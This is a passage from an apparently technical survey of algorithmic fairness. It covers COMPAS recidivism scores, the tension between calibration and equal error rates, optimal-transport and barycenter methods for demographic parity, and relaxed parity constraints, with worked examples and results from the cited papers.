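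Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

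"Low-risk" here means only that the single threshold would have released the person, so it includes people just below that threshold. The rule with equal detention rates would detain about 1,010 of the 3,377 defendants. About 170 of those detained would be low-risk, and the court would release the same number of riskier people in their place. The 9% is a relative increase in crime, not nine more crimes per hundred defendants.

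The single threshold has drawbacks too. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, the rates were 32% and 14%. Equal base rates would not necessarily remove such gaps. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, the group with more high-risk people still had higher detention and false positive rates.

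The estimates depend on what the objective includes. It weights every detention equally, although jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants, and it leaves out long-term effects. The baseline is an optimized rule rather than the decisions Broward's judges made, so the table does not show whether crime would have risen compared with actual practice.

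Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, but they note that with separate thresholds, a court could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. This would probably trigger the strictest form of U.S. constitutional review. They also suggest ways to reduce harm under a single threshold: collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision so that a mistake does less damage.

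### Doubts about the data

Much of the research on fair classification uses ProPublica's dataset, which has a serious construction error. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced the error to the cut-off date. The two-year dataset kept people screened too recently for two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, but dropped them if they had not. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

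The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does inflate precision. If the correction removed the same proportion of reoffenders from both groups, precision would fall from 63% to about 54% for black defendants and from 59% to about 50% for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the high-risk label was less reliable than either side believed. The criteria also still conflict, because this correction would leave the ratio of 1.63 unchanged.

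A deeper problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, a black defendant is more likely than a white one to be arrested for the same act, and a model trained on arrests will underestimate the risk posed by white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this less of a concern for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested resembles that of the offenders victims describe. ProPublica's main analysis also counted minor offences, so this bias is more likely to affect it. Its reporters matched records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400.

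### Keeping calibration by withholding information

Making a score less informative for one group can make errors more equal while keeping the score calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how someone could abuse this. Suppose 20% of each race will reoffend and a court detains anyone whose risk score exceeds 30%. An official who wants to release all white defendants sorts black defendants into scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the court detains only black defendants. They found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have the same effect.

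In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues use the same mechanism to reduce disparity. They define the error for people with the positive outcome as 1 − y, the average shortfall of their scores from 1, and the error for people with the negative outcome as x, their average score. Calibration fixes the ratio of these two errors within each group, so when base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can equalize only one of the errors, or one weighted combination of them, across groups. The method is called calibrated equalized odds, although it does not achieve equalized odds.

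The procedure picks the group with the smaller error and replaces the scores of a random share α of its members with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated, because a random selection from the group has the positive outcome at exactly that rate. To make the errors equal, the share has to be

α = (other group's error − this group's error) / (error if everyone got the base rate − this group's error)

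In the example population, the error, 1 − y, is 0.33 in A and 0.50 in B. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 would raise A's error only to 0.40, so the method cannot equalize the groups' errors. If better data lowered B's error to 0.36, the method would work with α = 0.4, withholding the scores of 40% of group A to close a gap of less than three points.

The method harms members of A whose scores were informative and benefits nobody in B. In a court, some of those harmed would be low-risk defendants who lose the evidence in their favour by chance. The method is therefore hard to defend unless calibration and equal average errors are both firm requirements.

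### Calibrated scores with equal decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to combine calibrated scores with equalized odds. They first prove a general version of the impossibility result, which states that no single output can meet both kinds of requirement when base rates differ and prediction is uncertain. They then require the score to be calibrated and the decision based on it to have equal error rates across groups.

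The equal opportunity rule from the credit section shows how this can work. It gave both groups in the example population a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.47. Of the people it accepted, 72% in A and 53% in B had the positive outcome; of those it refused, 36% in A and 20% in B did. A developer could give each person a new score equal to the percentage for their group and decision. These scores are calibrated, and a common threshold of 0.5 reproduces the original decisions.

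This is possible whenever, in every group, the accepted people have the positive outcome at least as often as the threshold requires and the refused people have it less often. Reich and Vijaykumar look for the best error rates that meet this condition, then use a linear program to find the calibrated score that produces them while changing the original score as little as possible. On the COMPAS data, their method removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

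They also simulated a lender that predicts whether people with more and less education can pay their housing bills.

| Method | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, all features | 0.517 | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| Calibrated score, equal opportunity | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Most accurate score, sensitive features left out | 0.591 | 0.603 | 0.518 |

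Equal opportunity without calibration had the same loss of 0.532, so adding calibration did not increase the lender's loss. Leaving out the sensitive features, a common practice, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups. Precision still differs between groups under this method, as Chouldechova's identity implies.

Another option is to leave some cases undecided. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that refers some people to a separate process, such as a more thorough review, so that the scores of those who remain have the same distribution in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, any common threshold then gives the two groups equal error rates and equal precision among the remaining people.

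In the example population, this would mean deferring 40 people in each group. Group A's would be 30 people who score 0.8 and 10 who score 0.6, and group B's would be 30 who score 0.2 and 10 who score 0.4. Most of the deferred cases would therefore have the most confident scores, whereas a reviewer would normally expect to receive the doubtful ones. Canetti and colleagues tried the approach on COMPAS scores, deferring only black defendants, only white defendants, or equal shares of both. The impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including the later review, so it cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the process might still count as procedurally fair if the review never makes mistakes.

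### Meeting several criteria approximately

The impossibility proofs concern exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. In experiments on five real datasets, they found that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate versions of their criteria are compatible only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two results are consistent because base rates that differ by several points can be close enough to meet the first condition.

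At the base rates in ProPublica's data, such a margin can narrow the gap in precision between groups. If both groups had a true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of 32%, precision would be 67.6% for black defendants and 56.1% for white defendants, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap falls to 6 points if each error rate differs by 5 points, with true positive rates of 60.5% for black defendants and 65.5% for white defendants, and false positive rates of 34.5% and 29.5%. But this requires a tool that is worse for black defendants on both error rates, which does little to address ProPublica's complaint.

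This arithmetic also doesn't show whether any available score can reach those rates. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* makes this criticism of Bell and colleagues, and its method considers only rates within the hulls of the groups' ROC curves. Precision is harder to handle than error rates because the rule affects both its numerator and its denominator. The method therefore fixes a central value for precision, which makes the constraint linear. It solves a linear program for each of many central values and keeps the best result.

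On the COMPAS data, the method aimed for gaps of at most 0.05 in all of the share flagged, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and precision. The table compares it with a method that targets only demographic parity. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who reoffend.

| Measure | Unadjusted | Demographic parity only | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
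| Gap in share flagged | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gap in precision | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gap in false omission rate | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Demographic parity lowered accuracy by one point and also brought the groups' error rates close together, but it doubled the gap in precision. Returning that gap to its original size lowered accuracy by six more points. Even a rule chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes reached an accuracy of only 0.62, so a better algorithm could have recovered very little of the loss. The gaps are uncertain by several points because the test groups are small.

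The disparity also moved to the false omission rate, the one measure that the method did not constrain. Under the four criteria, a low-risk label was much less reliable in one group than in the other. Constraining this measure too can greatly reduce accuracy and widen other gaps. On census income data with five groups, the method held the gaps in true positive rate, precision and false omission rate to about 0.11, but accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57 and the gap in positive decisions doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. Approximate parity on several criteria is possible, but its effect on accuracy and other gaps depends heavily on which criteria are constrained.

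### Changing the permitted gap later

An organisation may have to change its tolerance after deploying a model, for example because a regulator tightens the rules. FairBayes then searches for new thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep that search but train the model so that later adjustments lose less accuracy.

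The Guidance to Fairest-Boundary method is based on which decisions change as the tolerance grows. Suppose the most accurate threshold for group A is 0.5, but exact parity requires 0.6. People who score between 0.5 and 0.6 are then refused only for the sake of parity. When the organisation allows a small gap, the threshold falls, and the people just below 0.6 are accepted first. Accepting one of them raises the expected number of correct decisions by almost 0.2, while accepting someone just above 0.5 raises it by almost nothing. It therefore helps if the scores in this band lie close to 0.6. Training penalises their distance from the parity threshold, as well as wrong predictions.

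Sakata and Fukuchi trained one model per dataset and tested it at ten tolerances. They summarized each trade-off curve by the area it covers, where a larger area means better combinations of accuracy and parity. On COMPAS, their method scored 0.82 and FairBayes 0.76, but the FairBayes result varied by 0.08 across only five runs, so the difference is uncertain. The evidence of an advantage over FairBayes is stronger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the scores were 0.82 and 0.73 and varied much less. A method that needs a separate training run for every tolerance scored higher on COMPAS, at 0.84.

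Only an organisation that builds its own model can use the special training, so a county that buys a finished score like COMPAS is limited to the plain threshold search. The method also handles only two groups and does not cover equalized odds, the criterion closest to ProPublica's original complaint.

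## Law school and income data: matching groups' outputs by optimal transport

Setting a separate threshold for each group equalizes the groups' rates for one decision, but many scores are used for several decisions. A university might use predicted grades to admit students, award scholarships and assign tutors, each with its own cut-off. Thresholds that equalize admission rates can leave the other two rates unequal. Optimal transport adjusts the scores until every group has the same distribution, so any common threshold gives equal rates. It can also be applied to labels instead of scores, where it finds the lowest error rate that demographic parity allows.

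### Moving one distribution onto another

The mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the optimal transport problem in 1781, asking how to move a mass of earth to a new place with the least work. Here the earth is a group's distribution of scores, and the new place is a target distribution. A transport plan specifies what share of the people at each score moves to each new score. Each move has a cost, usually the distance between the two scores or its square, and the optimal plan has the lowest average cost. This lowest average cost is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions when the cost is distance, and the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance when the cost is squared distance.

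When scores are single numbers, an optimal plan keeps everyone in order. Suppose people at 0.2 and 0.6 have to move to 0.4 and 0.8. The squared distances add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if they stay in order, and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 if they switch order. So the lowest scorer in the group gets the lowest score in the target, the median scorer gets the median, and so on, which is called rank-matching or quantile matching.

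### Averaging scores at equal ranks

The groups also need a common target. The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution that all groups can reach at the lowest total cost, with each group weighted by its share of the population. For squared distance, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that a simple formula reaches it. Each person's new score is the weighted average of the scores found at their rank in every group:

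new score = π(A) × (A's score at that rank) + π(B) × (B's score at that rank)

where π is again the group's share of the population. If the original score is Bayes-optimal and has no ties, no other score with equal distributions across groups has a lower mean squared error. The increase in error equals the average squared distance that people's scores move. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) still builds on this result.

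In the example population the two groups are equally large, so the new score is a plain average.

| Rank within the group, from the bottom | Score in A | Score in B | New score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10–30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30–40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40–60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 70–90% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

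People who share a score have to be ranked by lottery. For instance, of the thirty people in group A who score 0.6, ten get a new score of 0.4 and twenty get 0.5.

Twenty people in each group now score exactly 0.5. If the lender accepts only people above 0.5, it accepts 40% of both groups. If it also accepts those at 0.5, it accepts 60% of both, and choosing among them by lottery gives any rate in between. Accuracy falls from 70% before the adjustment to 66% in every case. The mean squared error of the scores rises from 0.200 to 0.214.

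Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. Suppose 80% of candidates belong to a majority group, and the market salary at a given rank is $50,000 in the majority and $40,000 in the minority. Under the formula, both receive 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $48,000. Chzhen and colleagues note that an employer that hires one candidate from each group pays more than before, in this case $6,000 more. But if the workforce has the same make-up as the population, the total payroll does not change, because four majority employees lose $2,000 each for every minority employee who gains $8,000.

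### Counting the decisions that change

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, had arrived at rank-matching with a different goal, to change as few decisions as possible. They call equal score distributions across groups "strong demographic parity", because the groups then have equal acceptance rates at every threshold.

The threshold may not be known in advance, so the share of changed decisions is averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Moving someone's score from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those values, which is true of 20% of possible thresholds. The expected share of changed decisions therefore equals the average distance that scores move. In the example, scores move by 0.1 on average, so 10% of decisions change on average across thresholds, although 20% change at thresholds close to 0.5.

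With two groups of unequal size, the target that changes the fewest decisions is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores change. In the salary example, everyone at that rank would get $50,000, and the payroll would rise. Minimizing squared error instead changes both groups' scores, with larger changes for the smaller group.

### Thresholding the adjusted score

Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier estimates each person's probability of a positive label as well as possible and accepts everyone above 1/2. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved that under demographic parity the most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose barycenter score is at least 1/2. This classifier can therefore be obtained by fair regression (predicting a number under the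 parity constraint) followed by a threshold of 1/2.

For two groups, the result follows from the threshold formulas in the opening section, which put A's threshold λ / (2π(A)) above 1/2 and B's λ / (2π(B)) below it. Multiplying each threshold by its group's share and adding them makes the λ terms cancel:

π(A) × t(A) + π(B) × t(B) = 1/2

Under exact parity, both groups have the same share of people above their threshold, so the two thresholds are at the same rank. The left-hand side is then the barycenter score at that rank. Barycenter scores rise with rank, so the people above their own group's threshold are exactly those whose new score is above 1/2. In the example, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5.

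The theorem assumes that scores are continuous and have no ties, so the example uses a lottery to break ties. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's group. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), Divol and Gaucher proved that without this knowledge, the equivalence holds only if everyone accepted by a stricter version of the rule is also accepted by more lenient versions.

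Matching whole distributions therefore need not lower accuracy more than matching a single acceptance rate does. In the example, both lower accuracy by four points, which is also how much the scores' average distance from 1/2 falls (from 0.20 to 0.16). This holds for one yes-or-no decision at the most accurate threshold, but not for uses that rely on the score itself, such as setting an interest rate, because the new scores are no longer calibrated.

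Gaucher and colleagues extended the theorem to other measures of performance, including the F1-score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. Only the threshold changes. For the F1-score it is the value θ that solves

(overall base rate) × θ = average amount by which new scores exceed θ

where people below θ count as zero. In the example θ is 0.35, because both sides then equal 0.175. The lender accepts 70% of each group and reaches an F1-score of 0.70, compared with 0.69 if it accepts 60%. The same adjusted scores thus serve both goals.

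### Law school grades

Chzhen and colleagues turned their formula into a procedure that works with any trained model. It splits a set of records from each group in half, then uses one half to estimate where a new person's score ranks within their group and the other to find the scores at that rank in each group. A tiny amount of random noise breaks ties. The records don't need outcomes, so they are easier to collect than training data. The procedure needs to know the new person's group, because the same score has a different rank in each group.

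One of their five tests used 20,649 American law students from a study of bar exam results. The task was to predict grade point average, and the groups were white and non-white students. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. The gap in the table is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the two groups' shares of students below the cut-off, so it is the worst demographic parity gap that any threshold could produce.

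| Model | Mean squared error before | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Kernel | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gaps were modest to begin with and almost disappeared, but error rose by 32% to 40%. A competing method that included the constraint in the forest's training reached a gap of 0.04 with an error of 0.050. A university that could tolerate a gap that size would do better with that method.

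The loss of accuracy differed between two other datasets with the same original gap. On data about crime in 1,994 American communities, the forest's gap fell from 0.45 to 0.08 while its error rose by 65%, from 0.020 to 0.033. On the final grades of 649 Portuguese school students, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.02 while error rose by only 16%. Chzhen and colleagues argue that their method compares well because its percentage gain in fairness over competing methods exceeds its percentage loss in accuracy. The argument is weak because a percentage of a gap and a percentage of a squared error measure different things.

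They also proved a guarantee that holds for any model and any population. If the smaller group contributes n records, the expected gap is at most

6 / √(n + 1)

With 1,000 records the limit is 0.19, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 14,400 records. This is a worst-case limit, and actual gaps can be much smaller, as they were for the law students. But an organisation with a few hundred records from a minority group can't rely on the guarantee.

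### Income, credit and crime data

Jiang and colleagues tested rank-matching on yes-or-no predictions. Their main dataset, Adult, contains census records of 48,842 people, and the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The four groups were black women, white women, black men and white men. They trained a logistic regression, then matched ranks using 100 bins per group. They measured the gap by adding up each group's distance from the overall acceptance rate at a threshold of 0.5, so it is larger than a difference between two groups would be.

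| Dataset | Cases | Groups | Error before | After | Summed gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 4, by race and sex | 0.142 | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.013 |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 5, by age | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 2, by age | 0.248 | 0.258 | 0.124 | 0.068 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 8, by racial make-up | 0.116 | 0.321 | 0.581 | 0.226 |

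On the two large datasets, the method removed nearly all of the disparity, and accuracy on Adult fell by 3.2 points. On the small datasets, much of the disparity remained, and the crime predictions became useless. About 30% of the communities count as high-crime by definition, so labelling none of them high-crime would produce about as many errors as the adjusted classifier.

The comparison with group-specific thresholds is less informative because the baseline did not work as intended. Jiang and colleagues included a version of Hardt's method that shifts each group's scores by a constant, which should equalize acceptance rates at a threshold of 0.5, but its summed gap on Adult was still 0.327. By the theorem above, well-chosen thresholds should be as accurate as rank-matching for that one decision.

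### Transporting labels

A developer who only needs final decisions can use optimal transport to map people directly to labels. "Label transport" is an informal name for this, and most papers call it "optimal transport". Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, worked out the general case for any number of groups and labels.

In this method, each label is a corner of a simplex, which is a line segment for two labels, a triangle for three, and so on. A person's scores for the labels form a point in the simplex. Someone with a 50% chance of a low income, 30% of a middle income and 20% of a high one is at the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the label "low" is the corner (1, 0, 0). The coordinates differ by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Half the total is 0.5, which is also the probability that the label "low" is wrong. The same holds for every person and label, so if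 distance is measured this way, a classifier's error rate is the average distance it moves people from their points to the corners of their assigned labels.

Without a constraint, each person gets the label at the nearest corner. Demographic parity requires each label to go to the same share of every group. The lowest error rate under demographic parity is therefore the lowest transport cost of moving all groups to common label shares. If the scores are Bayes-optimal, no classifier that uses the same information and satisfies demographic parity can have a lower error rate.

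When scores take a limited number of values, a linear program finds the solution. Its variables are the share of each group that has a given score and gets a given label, and the share of each group that gets each label. It minimizes the expected errors under three conditions: everyone gets a label, the label shares add up correctly, and no label's share differs between groups by more than the permitted gap.

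In the example, one of the best solutions for exact parity accepts half of each group.

| Score | A: accepted | A: refused | B: accepted | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The expected number of errors is 34 in each group, which again gives an accuracy of 66%.

Swapping decisions leads to the same solution. Starting from the common threshold of 0.5, each swap refuses an accepted person in group A who scores 0.6 and accepts a refused person in group B who scores 0.4. Each swap loses 0.4 correct decisions on average, narrows the gap by two points and leaves the total number of acceptances unchanged. Twenty swaps reach parity. Optimal swapping exchanges the lowest-scoring accepted person in one group for the highest-scoring refused person in the other, so it is a form of label transport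 with a fixed number of acceptances.

The formula also applies when prediction is perfect. A lender that knew exactly who would repay (60% of A and 40% of B) would make no errors without a constraint, but demographic parity would force it to decide wrongly about 10% of people. Perfect prediction raises accuracy under parity from 66% to 90%, but also raises the accuracy lost to parity from 4 percentage points to 10.

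With three or more labels and continuous scores, the solution sets a fixed bonus for each label in each group and gives each person the label with the highest sum of score and bonus. If the person above belonged to a group with a bonus of 0.25 for the middle-income label and none for the others, they would get "middle", because 0.3 + 0.25 is more than 0.5. Group-specific thresholds are the two-label version of this rule.

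Poor scores lower the method's accuracy, but it still reaches the permitted gap as long as the developer knows how the scores are distributed in each group. Xian and colleagues proved that with two labels, the adjusted classifier's error rate exceeds the best fair classifier's by at most twice the average error in the scores. If scores are off by 0.03 on average, that means at most six more mistakes per hundred people. If the scores are calibrated, the adjusted classifier is the best fair one that can be derived from them.

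In practice the distributions are estimated from samples, so the gap can exceed the permitted limit by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's sample size. Halving this excess takes about four times as much data, and using more labels also requires more data.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a larger census dataset with 1.6 million people, the crime data, and online biographies used to predict occupations. Each test used a logistic regression and separate data for training, adjustment and evaluation. Their method reached smaller gaps and better trade-off curves than FairProjection, an earlier method for several groups and labels, especially on the biographies. With enough data, the measured gap followed the permitted one almost exactly. But with five racial groups and five income brackets, some disparity remained even when they permitted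 none, which they suspect was because the minority groups had too few records.

### Matching only part of the distribution

Matching whole distributions changes many scores without changing the resulting decisions. In the example, rank-matching changes the scores of 160 of the 200 people to change 40 decisions. If the lender needs parity only at a threshold of 0.5, it can lower the scores of 20 people in A from 0.6 to just below 0.5 and raise the scores of 20 people in B from 0.4 to just above it. This raises the mean squared error by 0.002, compared with 0.014 for the full match.

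*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) develops this idea for any finite list of thresholds. Scores are restricted to a grid, and each grid value has a penalty that depends on the group. Each person gets the value that best balances closeness to their original score against the penalty. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the groups' score distributions to match only above a chosen threshold, which suits a scholarship committee concerned only with top candidates. The share of people above the threshold can be fixed in advance or chosen to minimize error.

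Another compromise is to move every score part of the way to its barycenter value. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the geometry. If α is the share of the squared distance to the barycenter that may remain, each group has to move 1 − √α of the way. Moving halfway leaves a quarter of the squared distance and adds only a quarter of the error that a full move would add. In the example, though, this large reduction in distance narrows the acceptance gap at 0.5 only from 40 points to 30.

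Partial transport can also protect the ranking of people, which matters when a hospital or court works down a list from the top. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random person with the positive outcome ranks above a random person without it. A version that compares people across groups shows which group the ranking favours. The table gives both measures for the example, counting each tie as half.

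| Probability | Original scores | After full rank-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive above any negative (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A positive in A above a negative in B | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| A positive in B above a negative in A | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Full matching narrows the cross-group difference from 0.39 to 0.07, now in favour of B, and makes the overall ranking worse.

In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to preserve more ranking quality by changing fewer people's scores. They keep the advantaged group's scores fixed and transport only the scores of the top-scoring fraction λ of the disadvantaged group to those at the same ranks in the advantaged group. These top scorers are the most likely to have the positive outcome, so raising their scores corrects the ranking where it matters most. The developer tries values of λ from 0 to 1 and picks a point on the resulting trade-off curve.

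Liu and colleagues tested this on bank marketing data, COMPAS and 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. In the clinical records, 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients had a diagnosis. On the bank and COMPAS data, their method had a higher AUC at each cross-group gap than the methods they compared it with, including full rank-matching. On the autism data, full matching reached the smallest gap, but AUC dropped sharply. Partial transport took six minutes there, compared with less than a second, but this hardly matters because the adjustment runs only once.

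They also report that a version restricted to the highest-risk patients improved both fairness and ranking quality over the unadjusted model. That comparison has one of the flaws Cruz and Hardt warned about, because the restricted version starts from a second model trained specifically to rank the top scorers well. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the better model.

Partial transport is not designed to achieve demographic parity and may not bring it closer. With λ = 0.3 in the example, the twenty people in B who score 0.6 would move up to 0.8, and no decision at a threshold of 0.5 would change. The method can also change the ranking within a group. If the disadvantaged group has the higher scores, transport moves its top scorers down, possibly below members whose scores stay the same.

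### Pairing people by rank

Rank-matching treats people at the same rank in different groups as equivalent, even if their incomes, debts and histories differ completely, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the example, a person at the 35th percentile of group A has a 60% chance of repaying and a person at the 35th percentile of group B has a 20% chance, but both get a score of 0.4.

*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) addresses this problem by letting the developer choose the pairs. Its criterion, matched demographic parity, measures the average difference between the predictions for people paired across groups. If the pairing covers both groups completely and each pair gets the same prediction, the two groups' predictions have the same distribution, which satisfies ordinary demographic parity. Many pairings have this property, and a developer can choose one that joins people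 with similar features. But this is a method for training a model, and a lender that has bought only scores has no features to match on.

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* builds on the barycenter results for demographic parity to develop a method that meets causal requirements of this kind. Comparing people with their counterfactual selves is more meaningful than comparing them by rank alone, but it depends on a causal model of how group membership affects income, education and the other features, and data alone are rarely enough to determine which model is right.

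## Census income predictions: relaxing the parity constraint with linear programming

Exact parity is awkward to impose while a model is training, and it can lower accuracy more than an organisation will accept, so many methods relax it. Researchers use the term "linear relaxation" for two unrelated techniques. One constrains the difference between the groups' average scores instead of their shares of positive decisions. The other still uses the actual decisions, but allows the groups' shares of positive decisions to differ by a stated amount. Researchers have tested both largely on census data, where a common task is to predict whether someone has a high income.

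Groups with equal average scores can still receive very different decisions. Allowing a gap in decisions up to a stated limit has worked better. Cruz and Hardt used this method to adjust the most accurate model from each of several large collections, and no model in those collections had a better combination of accuracy and parity than the adjusted models.

### Replacing decisions with scores

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce its errors. A parity gap is little help in choosing these steps because it is calculated by counting decisions. A small change in the weights usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gap stays the same, and when someone does cross, the gap jumps. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that learning a yes-or-no classifier with equal error rates is computationally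 hard in general.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, get around this by limiting the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. The distance is positive for people the model accepts and negative for those it refuses. With two groups, the covariance is the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. These averages change smoothly with the model's weights, so standard optimization methods can handle the constraint. A developer can instead cap the increase in training loss and minimize the covariance. The model needs group labels only during training.

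Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, apply the same idea to equal opportunity, so they compare average scores only among people with the positive outcome. In a linear model, a group's average score depends only on its average features. Suppose an income model uses years of education and weekly working hours, and high earners in group A average one more year of education and two more hours of work than high earners in group B. Equal average scores then require

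(weight on education) × 1 + (weight on hours) × 2 = 0

If education counts in a person's favour, longer hours have to count against them. A model with more features can usually meet the constraint less drastically. Donini and colleagues show that for linear models, the constraint is equivalent to transforming the data before training. In their experiments, the method outperformed the best existing methods on four of five datasets and was competitive on the fifth.

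### Equal averages, unequal decisions

The weakness of this approach is that two groups can have the same average score but very different shares of people above a threshold. Suppose half of one group scores 0.9 and the other half scores 0.12, while everyone in a second group scores 0.51. Both groups average 0.51, so the relaxed constraint holds exactly, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts 50% of the first group and 100% of the second.

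In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved that the relaxed constraint also does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant added to everyone's score. Lowering the intercept has the same effect as raising the threshold, and either change can alter the real gap a great deal. In the example population from the opening section, the difference in average scores is 0.20 whatever threshold the lender sets.

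| Scores accepted | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Real gap | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and above | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 and above | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.20 |

Donini and colleagues were aware that the relaxed and real gaps can differ, and they proved a bound:

real gap ≤ relaxed gap + Δ

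Δ is calculated from scores rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the threshold at 0, and decisions counted as 1 or −1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's average decision and average score. For the two groups that average 0.51, the rescaled average is 0.02 in both. The average decision is 0 in the divided group and 1 in the other, so the differences are 0.02 and 0.98, and Δ is 0.5. The bound therefore allows a gap of 50 points, which is the actual gap.

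Donini and colleagues report that Δ was small in their experiments. Lohaus and colleagues reply that the bound is of little practical use because training does not constrain Δ to be small. A developer can calculate Δ only after training the model, and could then measure the real gap directly.

### How far the relaxed gap can mislead

Lohaus and colleagues trained models on six datasets, requiring a relaxed gap of zero. They used a linear model and one whose boundary can curve, and removed the group label from the features. The table shows some of their results for demographic parity under the constraint of Zafar and colleagues. All figures are averages over ten runs on test data. The relaxed gap can exceed 1 because distances from the boundary have no upper limit.

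| Dataset and model | Relaxed gap before | After | Real gap before | After | Error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
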